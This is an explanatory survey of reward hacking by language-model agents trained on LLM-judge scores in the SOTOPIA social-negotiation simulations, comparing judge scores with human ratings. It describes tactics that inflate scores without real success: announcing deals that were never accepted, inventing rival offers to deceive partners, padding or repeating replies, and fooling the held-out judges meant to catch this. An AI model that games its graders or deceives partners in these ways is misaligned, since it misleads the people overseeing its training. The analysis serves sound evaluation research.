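# Reward hacking of language model judges that score social goals

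## How is social success scored by a language model, and what counts as hacking the score?

Researchers teach language models to negotiate, persuade and cooperate through simulated conversations. The model they train or test is the *agent*, and whoever it talks to, usually another language model, is the *partner*. Each participant gets a private aim, called a *social goal*, such as selling a bicycle above a set price. When the conversation ends, another language model, the *judge*, reads it and grades how close each participant came to achieving its goal.

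Training on such grades makes the agent better at earning them, but not necessarily better at selling bicycles. If a judge overrates confident closing statements, an agent can get high grades by writing them. *Reward hacking* is a rise in the score used in training that comes from errors or omissions in the scoring rather than from better achievement. Only a few studies provide direct evidence about reward hacking on social goals, and most of them were run in a single simulated environment called SOTOPIA.

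### One episode in SOTOPIA

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has 90 scenarios and 40 characters, all generated by GPT-4 and then corrected by hand. Each character has an occupation, a personality, a set of values and a secret. If the two participants are strangers, they see nothing of each other's profiles, while friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything except the secrets. Neither participant sees the other's goal.

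In one bargaining scenario, a seller offers a new Samsung Galaxy S8 for $650. He has six and hints at a better price for buying more than one. The buyer's private instructions set a target of $454, with a penalty for paying significantly more and a bonus for paying less. The seller's instructions set a target of $610, with the penalty and bonus reversed. The targets are $156 apart, so no price meets both.

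The participants take turns, and on each turn a participant can speak, make a gesture or facial expression, perform a physical action, do nothing, or leave, all in text. The episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns. In one recorded episode, a person playing the buyer complained that a private sale comes without a shop's warranty and answered the seller's offer of $620 with a bid of $400. The seller had just revealed that $620 was slightly above his target, which a careful negotiator would not do. When GPT-4 played the buyer, it sometimes opened at exactly its target of $454, so any further haggling pushed the price above the target.

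Then the judge (GPT-4 in the original study) reads the transcript. Unlike the participants, it is given everyone's goals. To score goal completion, it is instructed to restate the participant's goal, analyse how far the participant achieved it, and give an integer from 0 to 10, called the *goal score*.

### Seven scores and one average

Goal completion is one of seven dimensions, each with its own question and score range. A *rubric* is a written list of such dimensions or criteria.

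| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the participant reached its social goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it gained new and important information |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or suffered, along with any effect on reputation |
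| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Gains and losses, from cash to job prospects |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it leaked secrets or hidden intentions |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke moral rules or laws |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the seven dimension scores. For GPT-4 as an agent, Zhou and colleagues report mean scores of 9.28 for believability, 7.62 for goal completion, 3.73 for knowledge, 1.94 for relationship, 0.81 for financial benefit, −0.14 for secrets and −0.07 for social rules. These average 3.31.

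The overall score can run from about −4.3 to 5.7, because the dimensions have different ranges, so 3.31 is a stronger result than it would be on a ten-point scale. The dimensions also contribute unequally to the average. Believability supplies 40% of GPT-4's total, whereas perfect discretion and manners add nothing because those two scales have a maximum of zero. An extra point for goal completion raises the average by 0.14, and so does an extra point for picking up information. An agent could therefore raise its overall score by picking up more information while getting worse prices for phones.

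This is one reason to train on the goal score alone or to weight it heavily. Another is that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more closely on goal completion than on any other dimension.

### From a score to a trained agent

The simplest way to use the score is only to select an expert's good conversations, which an agent is then trained to copy, a method known as behaviour cloning. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play both characters and score how well they met their goals. They kept the conversations that scored well and fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, to produce the expert's next turn from the conversation so far.

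Their other method, self-reinforcement, replaces the expert with the agent. The agent plays both characters, GPT-4 scores the conversations, and the agent trains on those that score best. Because the score selects among the agent's own habits, a habit that misleads the judge into giving a high score stays in the training data along with habits that deserve one. Wang and colleagues used 100 generated tasks per round and ten conversations per task. GPT-4 wrote the tasks, served as the expert, filtered the data and graded the finished agents. They also collected human ratings and found that GPT-4 overrated the agents they had trained.

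In reinforcement learning, the agent writes new replies throughout training, each reply receives a numerical reward, and the update makes replies with high rewards more likely. The reward can come directly from a judge. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) describes training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on SOTOPIA with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the source of reward. The goal score was one component of the reward, along with others, such as whether the reply followed the chosen strategy.

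Or the number can come from a *reward model*, a smaller model that learns to imitate the judge's scores so that training can compute them cheaply. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, built one in several steps. GPT-4o first gave the finished conversation a goal score *G*. It then looked back over the whole conversation and gave each utterance a share of the credit, *A*, between 0 and 1. The label for an utterance was the product:

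*r* = *G* × *A*

In a conversation with a goal score of 9, an utterance with a credit of 0.5 gets a label of 4.5. The full method does the same for relationship and knowledge, rescales the results and averages them with the goal label. The reward model learned to predict these labels using only the conversation up to that point. The agent first learned to imitate GPT conversations, then trained against the reward model with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several candidate replies and favours the ones that score above the rest.

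By this stage the agent is optimising one model's predictions of another model's judgments. Errors can enter through the judge's original grade, the division of credit, or the predictions.

### Four reasons a score can rise

Definitions of reward hacking differ in breadth. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it broadly, as arising whenever reinforcement learning optimises an imperfect stand-in for the real aim. Taken literally, that covers all training on judge scores, because no judge is perfect. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as the agent learning to cater to the training judge, so that it earns high rewards from that judge but not from a stronger judge on unfamiliar test cases. For social agents, Yu and colleagues speak of reward hacking when an improvement is confined to one partner model, depends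 on one evaluator, or fails to carry over to people.

That last definition is useful as a list of warning signs, but it doesn't distinguish a gullible partner from a gullible judge. The phone sale shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the buyer's goal score rises from 5 to 9 during training. At least four things could explain the increase.

The judge may be misreading the transcript. It records a sale when the buyer ends with a cheerful line about sending the $450 right away, even though the seller never accepted that price.

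The rubric may omit something that matters. The buyer gets the price down to $450 a phone by promising to buy three of the seller's six. A buyer who wanted only one phone would then have committed to spending $1,350. The judge interprets the deal correctly and follows its instructions in giving a high goal score, because the goal mentions only the price of the item.

The agent may be exploiting its partner. Perhaps the partner model concedes whenever someone repeats a demand three times. The agreed price really is $450 and the judge is right to credit it, but the same tactic would fail against a person or a model that concedes less easily.

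Or the agent has actually improved. It opens at $400, gives reasons, and settles below $454 with many different sellers.

Only misreading and omission count as hacking the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls these two faults verifier failure and rubric-design limitations, and found that stronger judges substantially reduce the first but leave the second in place. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable graders, describes a model trained on medical rubrics with a strong judge. Other judges, who graded without the rubric, still preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. That percentage can't be assumed to hold for negotiation, but the same reasoning applies, since a judge that read the phone transcript more carefully would still give the three-phone buyer a high goal score.

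When an agent exploits its partner, the fault is in how it practiced, and the remedy is to train it with more varied partners. Testing it with different partners can expose a trick that works on only one of them, but not a trick that works on the judge if the same judge grades every conversation. Yu and colleagues tested their agent with five partner models and with five judges, and report that the gains held up in both checks.

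A single conversation can involve more than one of these faults. Yu and colleagues mention that a misleading claim may help a negotiator get a better outcome. If an agent acting as the buyer invents a rival offer and the seller believes it, the agent gets a price that is really lower, but does so by exploiting its partner. If honesty matters and the training reward leaves it out, the rubric is also incomplete.

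A flaw in the judge leads to hacking only if the agent finds it, which doesn't always happen. In an experiment that *Checking the Checkers* summarises, researchers planted eight known biases in judges. Agents learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

### Why social goals are exposed

In mathematics and programming, a grader can often compare an answer with a key or run a program against tests. A goal like persuading a friend to join a trip has no key, so the score depends on the judge's opinion. Judges that work through rubrics seem to err mostly by being too generous. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, on science rubrics, a weak judge wrongly accepted 19.8% of the time and wrongly rejected 4.4% of the time. Wrong acceptance, whose rate is called the *false-positive rate*, is the more dangerous error here because an agent that receives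 undeserved credit by chance is encouraged to repeat whatever earned it.

The judge also sees only text. SOTOPIA records an episode as the task and the list of actions so far, and does not track inventories or bank balances. When a buyer writes that he hands over the cash, no payment exists beyond that sentence, so the judge has nothing to check it against.

Social outcomes also consist partly of what people say about them. Two parties have a deal once both say so, and the best available evidence that an agent comforted a friend is her writing that she feels better. Such statements are weaker evidence when the partner agrees easily, and language models tend to be accommodating. Zhou and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 keeps rephrasing the other side's words before it answers, and that it proposes compromises where people hold out for what they want. They suspect that training on human feedback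 has made it overly helpful. With such a partner, "that sounds good" can mean consent or just politeness, and the transcript also contains the agent's own upbeat summary.

The wording of the goal question may add to the problem. It ties a higher score to progress towards the goal, and the guidelines for human annotators told them to give some credit for effort even when a participant failed. This is a sensible way to score people, but it rewards an agent in training for visible effort, which is easy to write. The believability question checks for pointless repetition and excessive politeness, but the goal question does not, so these checks have no effect when an agent is trained on the goal score alone.

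### Checks on the score

The most direct check is a *human rating*, the score that human annotators give to the same conversation on the same scale. The *judge-human gap* is the judge's mean score for an agent minus the mean human rating for that agent. Good ratings are slow to collect. Zhou and colleagues accepted only 43 of 235 applicants as annotators, assigned two of them to each episode, and estimate that each task takes 10 to 15 minutes. People who answer the same questions as the judge can also miss what the rubric leaves out. For example, an annotator who looks only at the target price may also give the three-phone buyer a 10.

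Some goals have a *checkable outcome*, so they can be scored without a judge's opinion. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a buyer whose reward is 0 if it pays its whole budget and 1 if it drives the price down to the seller's cost. A bid above the budget receives a penalty of −1. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) similarly rewards a seller according to the fraction of the possible surplus it captures. If the seller's private cost is $500 and the list price is $650, a sale at $590 captures $90 of the possible $150, or 0.6. Both studies use this kind of calculation instead of a judge to set the training reward, but it can also be used to check a judge's scores. For example, if a phone buyer with a target of $454 pays $600, a goal score of 9 is plainly wrong.

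Checkable outcomes also have limits. A price doesn't show whether the agent exploited a weak partner, and someone still has to establish what the parties agreed. *SOTOPIA-S4* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2025) simulated hiring negotiations in which each possible salary and start date was worth a fixed number of points. Disagreeable candidates closed no deals but still averaged 4,180 points, so points were apparently awarded for something other than a concluded agreement.

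When researchers have no price to look up and no budget for annotators, they use a *held-out judge*, one that played no part in training. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) gives an example from a related task, imitating human conversation. Its agents learned to raise their scores from a small Qwen judge by writing very long replies, asking needless clarifying questions and repeating earlier turns verbatim. All of these tricks worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, which supplied no training rewards.

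A difference between two judges' scores at a single moment is weak evidence of hacking, since one judge may just be more lenient. *Rubric Dropout* grades the agent with both judges every 20 training steps and checks whether the scores drift apart. If the training judge is always one point too generous, the gap stays at one point, so a gap that grows to two points needs another explanation. The gap between judge and human scores is likewise hard to interpret after training unless someone also measured it before.

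A held-out judge can also be fooled. *Checking the Checkers* describes a case in which agents trained against judges that reason before grading also fooled the stronger judge meant to catch them. When two language models share a weakness, their scores can rise together, and comparing them won't reveal the problem.

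## How closely does the judge agree with people before training starts?

The case for training on the goal score rests largely on one test that Zhou and colleagues ran in 2023 with an early version of GPT-4. Later studies still cite the result to justify their choice of judge, although that model is long out of date.

### The original test

The paper's appendix lists 222 episodes, 180 between two models and 42 with at least one human participant (the main text gives two hundred). Two annotators read each episode and rated both participants on all seven dimensions, without knowing whether a person or a model played each character. GPT-4 rated the episodes using the same instructions, and the researchers compared its scores with the average of the human ratings.

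The annotators agreed with each other only moderately. Zhou and colleagues grouped the ratings into five bins and report a kappa of 0.503, where 0 is the agreement expected from random choice and 1 is perfect agreement. That works out to two annotators choosing the same bin about 60% of the time. The appendix also gives a pairwise agreement of 84.85%, which presumably counts close ratings as agreement.

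The table shows the Pearson correlation between GPT-4's scores and the averaged human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the points fall on a rising straight line when one set of scores is plotted against the other, and 0 means the two sets have no linear relation.

| Dimension | Characters played by models | Characters played by people |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
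| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secret | 0.22 | not reported |

On a conference slide, Zhou and colleagues described the agreement as strong on some dimensions, weak on others, and significantly worse when GPT-4 evaluated human behaviour. That is mostly right, but goal completion and social rules are exceptions, and the paper's text mentions only the first. The column for people is based on far fewer conversations, so small differences between the columns don't mean much.

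With a correlation of 0.71, a straight-line relation with the human ratings accounts for only about half of the variation in GPT-4's goal scores, because 0.71 squared is about 0.5. Part of the rest is noise in the human ratings, since no judge could perfectly match annotators who often disagree with each other.

The correlations for secrets and social rules are low partly because characters rarely leak a secret or break a rule. Most scores are therefore 0, and a handful of disagreements determines the correlation. But GPT-4 was also lenient on these two dimensions, often giving much higher scores than even the more generous of the two annotators.

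Neither a different prompt nor a different model improved agreement with people. When the researchers told GPT-4 what each range of scores meant, its correlation on goal completion stayed at 0.71, but its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.35 on believability and from 0.33 to −0.59 on social rules. Llama 2, an open model tried as the judge in a pilot, reached only 0.24 on goal completion.

### Why the goal score became the reward

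Goal completion had the highest correlation in both columns, which made it the natural choice for a reward. It also suited the design of SOTOPIA, which treats social goals as the main drivers of a character's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues suggested in an appendix that future work could take rewards from the automated judge. Yu and colleagues later defined the goal score as their primary training signal, and *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* still focuses on the goal and overall scores.

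*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) justifies using GPT-4o as its main judge by citing the original validation, particularly the agreement on goal completion. The paper says that its two alternative judges, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, have not been validated against human annotators in SOTOPIA, and calls their results supplementary for that reason. The original validation did not cover GPT-4o either, because Zhou and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4.

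### High correlation, wrong scores

A correlation measures whether conversations that people rate higher also get higher scores from the judge, but not whether the scores themselves are right. That second property is *calibration*. When a well-calibrated judge gives a 7, people give about 7 on average.

| Negotiation | Human rating | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 7 |
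| D | 7 | 9 |
| E | 8 | 10 |

The correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores is exactly 1, but every score from the judge is two points too high. Someone who saw only the judge's scores would report a mean of 7.2 for an agent that people rate at 5.2.

A constant error like this matters for reporting results but does little harm in training. GRPO, the algorithm that Yu and colleagues used, compares candidate replies with one another, so adding two points to every reply's score doesn't change the comparison. Errors that depend on what the agent does are more dangerous.

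Over 74% of GPT-4's scores fell within one standard deviation of the human scores. The slide shortens this to alignment with human judgment 74% of the time, which sounds like exact matches. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it more often scored too high than too low. In the average scores, how much too high varied with the agent and the dimension. No one had yet trained these agents on the judge's scores.

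| Agent | Goal: judge | Goal: people | Gap | Believability: judge | Believability: people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.62 | 7.30 | 0.32 | 9.28 | 7.63 | 1.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.45 | 5.19 | 1.26 | 9.15 | 6.80 | 2.35 |
| Llama 2 | 5.38 | 4.27 | 1.11 | 8.10 | 4.28 | 3.82 |

The comparison is rough, because the annotators rated only a sample of the episodes and the human averages leave out MPT, the weakest model in the study. GPT-4 overrated itself least, which counts against the idea that it favours its own writing. Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the believability scores, because they exceed the human scores by more than twice as much for Llama 2 as for GPT-4.

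On the 20 hardest tasks, the judge sometimes gave lower goal scores than people did. When GPT-4 played opposite a person, the judge gave it 4.85 and people gave it 5.25. The human partners in those conversations got 5.95 from the judge and 6.53 from people. When two people talked to each other, the scores nearly matched, at 6.15 from the judge and 6.05 from people. The judge therefore didn't always overrate goals before training, so a researcher who measures a gap after training can't assume it was there before. A high correlation with human ratings doesn't rule out a gap either. Among the trained agents that Yu and colleagues compared, GPT-4o's scores correlated best with human ratings for the agent it overrated most.

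In a sixth phone negotiation, the buyer announces a sale that the seller never accepted. People give this a 3 and the judge gives it a 10. If there is one such conversation among a hundred like A to E, the correlation is still 0.97, and a researcher validating the judge would see no reason to worry. If an agent learns to announce sales this way and does so in half of its conversations, the correlation drops to 0.19. The judge is the same in both cases, but optimisation has changed the conversations it scores.

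### Long histories

A milder version of this happened in SOTOPIA without any training. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) put pairs of characters through chains of 40 episodes, with memory of the earlier ones. When they read the transcripts, they noticed that GPT-4 overestimated believability and missed obvious failures, such as characters repeating sentences, ignoring direct questions, or confusing the current scene with an earlier one. The overestimates generally came late in a chain, when the context was much longer, and Goel and Zhu think this is why the original validation missed the problem.

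Their remedy was a checklist of eight yes-or-no items. A character should

- avoid repeating the same sentence,
- keep to its own traits,
- speak in line with its goals in the scenario,
- leave promptly once both sides have settled their goals,
- avoid reciting its private goal word for word,
- keep the conversation moving,
- respond to what the other character says, and
- open in a way that fits the scene.

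GPT-4 marks each item, and every failure takes 5 points off the believability score, down to a minimum of 0:

corrected score = max(initial score − 5 × failed items, 0)

A character that starts with a score of 9 drops to 4 after one failure and to 0 after two, so the individual verdicts have to be reliable. For each item, Goel and Zhu took 50 episodes that GPT-4 had passed and 50 that it had failed, shuffled them, and had one person mark them again.

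The annotator's agreement with GPT-4 varied by checklist item. The annotator disagreed with only 1 of GPT-4's 50 passes on responding to the other character, but with 17 of 50 on reciting the private goal and 14 of 50 on leaving promptly. GPT-4 was also sometimes too strict. The annotator rejected 17 of its 50 fail verdicts on how the episode opened, and each of those mistakes would take 5 points off a character's score. Breaking a vague question into concrete ones evidently helped GPT-4 detect more problems, but on some items a pass was still weak evidence that the character had behaved well. The annotator checked only the verdicts, not whether subtracting 5 points per failure gives the score a person would give. The checklist also leaves the goal score unchanged, since it corrects only believability.

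### Single utterances

Yu and colleagues needed agreement on individual utterances, because their reward model is trained on a label for each one. They had four people annotate every utterance in 20 dialogues. GPT-4o's labels correlated with those of the four annotators at 0.636, 0.664, 0.756 and 0.771. Correlations between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.717 to 0.931.

GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators averaged about 0.71, compared with 0.82 among the annotators themselves, though the ranges overlap. Three of the four annotators agreed less with GPT-4o than with any of the other annotators. GPT-4o's agreement is still decent for a task as subjective as dividing up credit for a conversation. However, the sample was only 20 dialogues, and the researchers had already refined the labelling prompt against existing human annotations.

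As with the episode scores, these correlations would be the same if GPT-4o rated everything too high by a constant amount. They also cover only GPT-4o's labels, while the agent trains on the reward model's predictions of those labels.

Yu and colleagues argue that human agreement on these labels isn't strictly necessary, because the labels are an intermediate step and the real test is whether the finished agent does better according to both language models and people. That seems right in principle, but it means relying mostly on the human evaluation at the end.

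### Newer judges

Judges have improved since 2023, but most tests of newer judges cover other tasks or compare the judges with something other than human goal ratings. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) compared several judges with 12 annotators on 37 conversations, in which the assistant wasn't trying to persuade anyone. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.57 with the annotators and GPT-4.1 reached 0.60. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both reached 0.68, slightly above the 0.65 that the annotators reached with each other.

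Claims that a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other can be misleading. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models, found higher agreement between its judge and people than among its annotators. According to the paper, this is probably because the researchers compared the judge with an average of three ratings, which smooths out individual noise, but compared the annotators with each other one by one. A judge can score higher on such a comparison without being a better rater than any of the annotators.

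*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the judge's agreement with people in the same way as people's agreement with each other. Five annotators and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, looked for inconsistent and uncooperative behaviour in 36 conversations. The judge's rank correlations with people were 0.546 for consistency and 0.586 for collaborativeness, comparable to those between people. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* reports correlations for Claude Opus 4.5 of only 0.34 on the intention of replies and 0.35 on their style.

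Some of the old difficulties also persist. *Sentipolis* (2026), which simulates emotional characters, had graduate-level linguists and language model judges score the same material. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha (another measure that corrects for chance) was 0.825 with all dimensions pooled, but the best single dimension, believability, reached only 0.732. Pooling can inflate agreement because it also counts agreement about which dimensions usually score higher than others. On one dimension, the judge's scores bunched near the top of the scale, which lowered agreement. Violations of social rules were so rare that the agreement figures for that dimension were meaningless, much as one would expect from SOTOPIA.

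Two studies compare judges' scores with outcomes. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) uses real debates in which participants marked the replies that had changed their view, which is a better standard for persuasion than an annotator's opinion. It reports that the judge's scores separate marked from unmarked replies well, as measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked reply scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Like a correlation, ROC-AUC would not change if the judge added two points to every score.

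The largest comparison is in *SocialGym* (2026), which had Qwen3.8-27B score 4,588 episodes of multiplayer games with known results on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions. For the competitive games, the paper checked whether the player with the higher reward in a pair also had the higher overall score. This was true for 92.5% of 15,501 pairs with different rewards, counting ties as half. Agreement was 81.0% without the goal dimension, so the goal score helps identify who did better. But the transcripts include the outcomes of the games, so the judge could read who had won. In a conversation about whether a friend will join a trip, the judge can read the outcome only if a participant states it.

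## Do judge scores and human ratings move apart during training?

Judge scores and human ratings moved apart in *SOTOPIA-π*, the first study to give clear evidence on the question. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B in stages on conversations that GPT-4 had scored highly. GPT-4 rated the finished agent nearly as good as GPT-4 itself at reaching its goals, but human raters scored it almost a full point below GPT-4.

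### The gap in SOTOPIA-π

The comparison covers 14 scenarios that are hard for both language models and people. Each agent played each scenario against GPT-3.5 with two different pairs of characters, for a total of 28 conversations per agent. GPT-4 and crowd workers scored how well the agent achieved its goal.

| Agent | Judge | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
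| Mistral-7B after self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B after behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B after cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The finished agent scored 0.18 points below GPT-4 in the judge's ratings and 0.96 points below it in human ratings. Training improved the agent on both measures, but human ratings rose by 1.40 points while the judge's scores rose by 2.46, so the human gain was only a little over half as large.

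Most of the gap between judge scores and human ratings opened during behaviour cloning, which raised judge scores by 1.57 and human ratings by only 0.66. The self-reinforcement that followed, in which the agent trained on the fifth of its own conversations that the judge scored highest, raised judge scores by 0.89 and human ratings by 0.74.

The judge had less influence over the cloning data. For each task, Wang and colleagues kept the two best conversations for each character, plus any others in which both characters scored above the task average or the overall average, whichever was lower. This is a fairly low bar, so strong selection by the judge is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. A more plausible explanation, though untested, is that a small model picks up GPT-4's manner more easily than its skill. It can learn to acknowledge the seller's position, give reasons and propose a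 compromise, and still agree to pay $520 for the phone. If the judge gives some credit for manner, it will overrate such an agent. That would still be reward hacking, but the agent would have copied the misleading behaviour from GPT-4 instead of discovering it.

The gap between the judge's scores and human ratings grew most on the goal score, the only score used to select conversations for training. The gap also grew on knowledge, from 1.52 to 2.34, but it fell from 3.00 to 1.91 on believability and from 1.11 to 0.28 on social rules. These changes nearly cancel out in the average of all seven dimensions, where the gap was 0.84 before training and 0.85 after. A researcher who compared only the overall scores with human ratings would have concluded that training had not changed the judge's accuracy.

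### How solid is that result?

With only 28 conversations per agent, the averages are noisy. The human-rated difference between the finished agent and GPT-4 has a p-value of 0.213, so a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in five if the two were equally good. The improvement over untrained Mistral also narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, with a p-value of 0.059. Both tests compare agents with each other. A direct test of the gap between judge scores and human ratings would be more sensitive, because the judge and the annotators scored the same conversations and an unusually easy or hard one would affect both scores.

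The near-tie with GPT-4 was partly luck. Wang and colleagues also had the judge score 140 conversations from the same 14 scenarios. On that larger set, the finished agent averaged 5.34 and GPT-4 averaged 5.92, a difference of 0.58 instead of 0.18. The gain from the final self-reinforcement stage shrank from 0.89 to 0.09. People rated only the smaller set of 28, so the gap between judge scores and human ratings on the larger set is unknown.

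The gap between judge scores and human ratings also varies between studies for reasons unrelated to training. GPT-4 overrated GPT-3.5 by 1.26 points in the original SOTOPIA validation but by only 0.13 here, where the scenarios and annotators were different. The gap of 1.42 is therefore informative mainly because the untrained models in the same table have gaps of 0.13 to 0.64.

A later result makes chance a less likely explanation. Yu and colleagues repeated the SOTOPIA-π method with Qwen2.5-7B instead of Mistral, GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 as the judge, and new annotators. The judge gave the resulting agent 6.84 and people gave it 5.41, a gap of 1.43. The two papers share several authors, so this isn't an independent replication.

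### The human evaluation of Sotopia-RL

Yu and colleagues conclude that the gains of their own method, Sotopia-RL, do not come from reward hacking. Their human evaluation used the same 14 hard scenarios, again with 28 conversations per setting. Four annotators from the project first rated five sample conversations, discussed their disagreements and agreed on common scores. Two of them then rated each conversation without knowing which method had produced which agent.

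The table compares the SOTOPIA-π agent with two agents that Yu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. One was rewarded only for goal completion. The other, trained with the full method, received an average of goal, relationship and knowledge rewards.

| Agent | Judge | People | Gap | Judge-human correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.674 |
| Goal-only reward | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.754 |
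| Three-dimension reward | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.866 |

The judge scored the goal-only agent 0.37 higher than the SOTOPIA-π agent, and people rated it 0.39 higher. The goal-only agent had been trained heavily on predicted goal scores, so this result counts against the idea that more optimisation always widens the gap between judge scores and human ratings. The full method, which adds relationship and knowledge rewards, raised the judge's score by another 0.60 but the human rating by only 0.09, about 15% of the judge's increase.

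The two reinforcement learning agents come from separate training runs that began from the same cloned model, so the table compares reward designs and doesn't show whether the gap between judge scores and human ratings grew during training. The annotators also rated the cloned model, but the published table omits its human score, so readers can't calculate how much either run changed the gap.

The judge's scores and the human ratings may also cover different sets of conversations. The judge's three values are identical to the averages that the paper reports for the hard benchmark, which uses ten pairs of characters per scenario, or 140 conversations. In SOTOPIA-π, moving from 28 conversations to 140 changed the judge's average by 0.03 to 0.59 points, depending on the agent. The gap for the full method is 0.51 points wider than for the goal-only agent, so such a mismatch could account for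 all of the widening.

The human ratings alone don't have this problem, but they rose by only 0.09, and 28 conversations are too few to distinguish that from no gain or from a gain of 0.60. Wang and colleagues couldn't establish a difference of 0.96 with the same number of conversations. Yu and colleagues say the human evaluation confirms their improvements. That is a reasonable reading for reinforcement learning as a whole, since both agents beat the SOTOPIA-π agent by 0.4 to 0.5 points, although the paper gives no significance test for the human ratings. The ratings barely support an extra gain from the three-dimension reward, but they don't rule it out.

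### The rising correlation

The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human ratings rose from 0.674 for the SOTOPIA-π agent to 0.866 for the full method. On its face, this is the opposite of what reward hacking should produce. If an agent had learned tricks that work on the judge but not on people, the judge should become worse at telling the agent's good conversations from its bad ones.

This correlation is evidence against hacking in which the agent uses a trick in some conversations but not others. It would not reveal a trick used in every conversation, because adding a constant error to every score doesn't change the correlation. The full method has both the highest correlation and the widest gap between judge scores and human ratings, as one would expect if the judge were adding roughly the same bonus to everything the agent does.

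The increase is also uncertain. If each correlation comes from 28 independent pairs of scores, the 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 0.40 to 0.84 for the lowest correlation and 0.73 to 0.94 for the highest. Correlations also tend to rise when outcomes are more spread out, so an agent that either clearly succeeds or clearly fails is easier to rank than one that usually gets halfway. The paper doesn't report how spread out the outcomes were.

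### Five judges

Yu and colleagues next argue that the improvement doesn't depend on GPT-4o. They scored the agents with four other judges, and the conversation partner was always the cloned model.

| Judge | Behaviour cloning | Goal-only reward | Three-dimension reward | Gain from the added rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 6.76 | 7.35 | 8.25 | 0.90 |
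| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.06 | 6.49 | 7.35 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83 | 7.05 | 7.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.19 | 7.49 | 8.05 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o supplied the labels for the reward model, but the gain from the added rewards was larger under three of the four other judges than under GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the agent did not simply overfit to GPT-4o's peculiarities, because an agent that had should gain most when GPT-4o is the judge.

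But the gain from the added rewards, shown in the last column, is between 0.56 and 0.90 according to the five judges and only 0.09 according to human raters. Even Claude, the strictest judge, gave the full method 7.35, 1.46 points above the human rating of 5.89. Either the human sample missed a real improvement, or all five judges respond to something that people don't value.

Swapping judges doesn't distinguish between these, because all five may overrate warm and detailed replies. An omission in the rubric, like the one that gives the buyer of three phones a high score, would also remain after the swap.

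A similar problem affects the argument that Sotopia-RL goes beyond copying GPT-4o. With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained agent scored 7.17 on the hard scenarios and GPT-4o scored 6.97 in the same role. Yu and colleagues reason that pure imitation could at best have equalled GPT-4o, which seems right. However, GPT-4o was also the judge, and an agent that had learned what raises GPT-4o's scores would overtake it on this measure too. The comparison shows that training did more than imitate, but not whether the additional gain came from skill. In SOTOPIA-π, a similar comparison with the expert model looked much worse for the trained model when people did the rating.

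### Five partners

The other swap keeps GPT-4o as the judge and changes who the agent talks to.

| Partner | Behaviour cloning | Goal-only reward | Three-dimension reward | Gain of full method over cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned model | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 | 1.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 | 0.38 |
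| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 | 0.76 |

The full method beat behaviour cloning with every partner, and its largest gain came with GPT-4o, not the cloned model. An agent that had only learned to exploit the cloned model's weaknesses wouldn't show this pattern.

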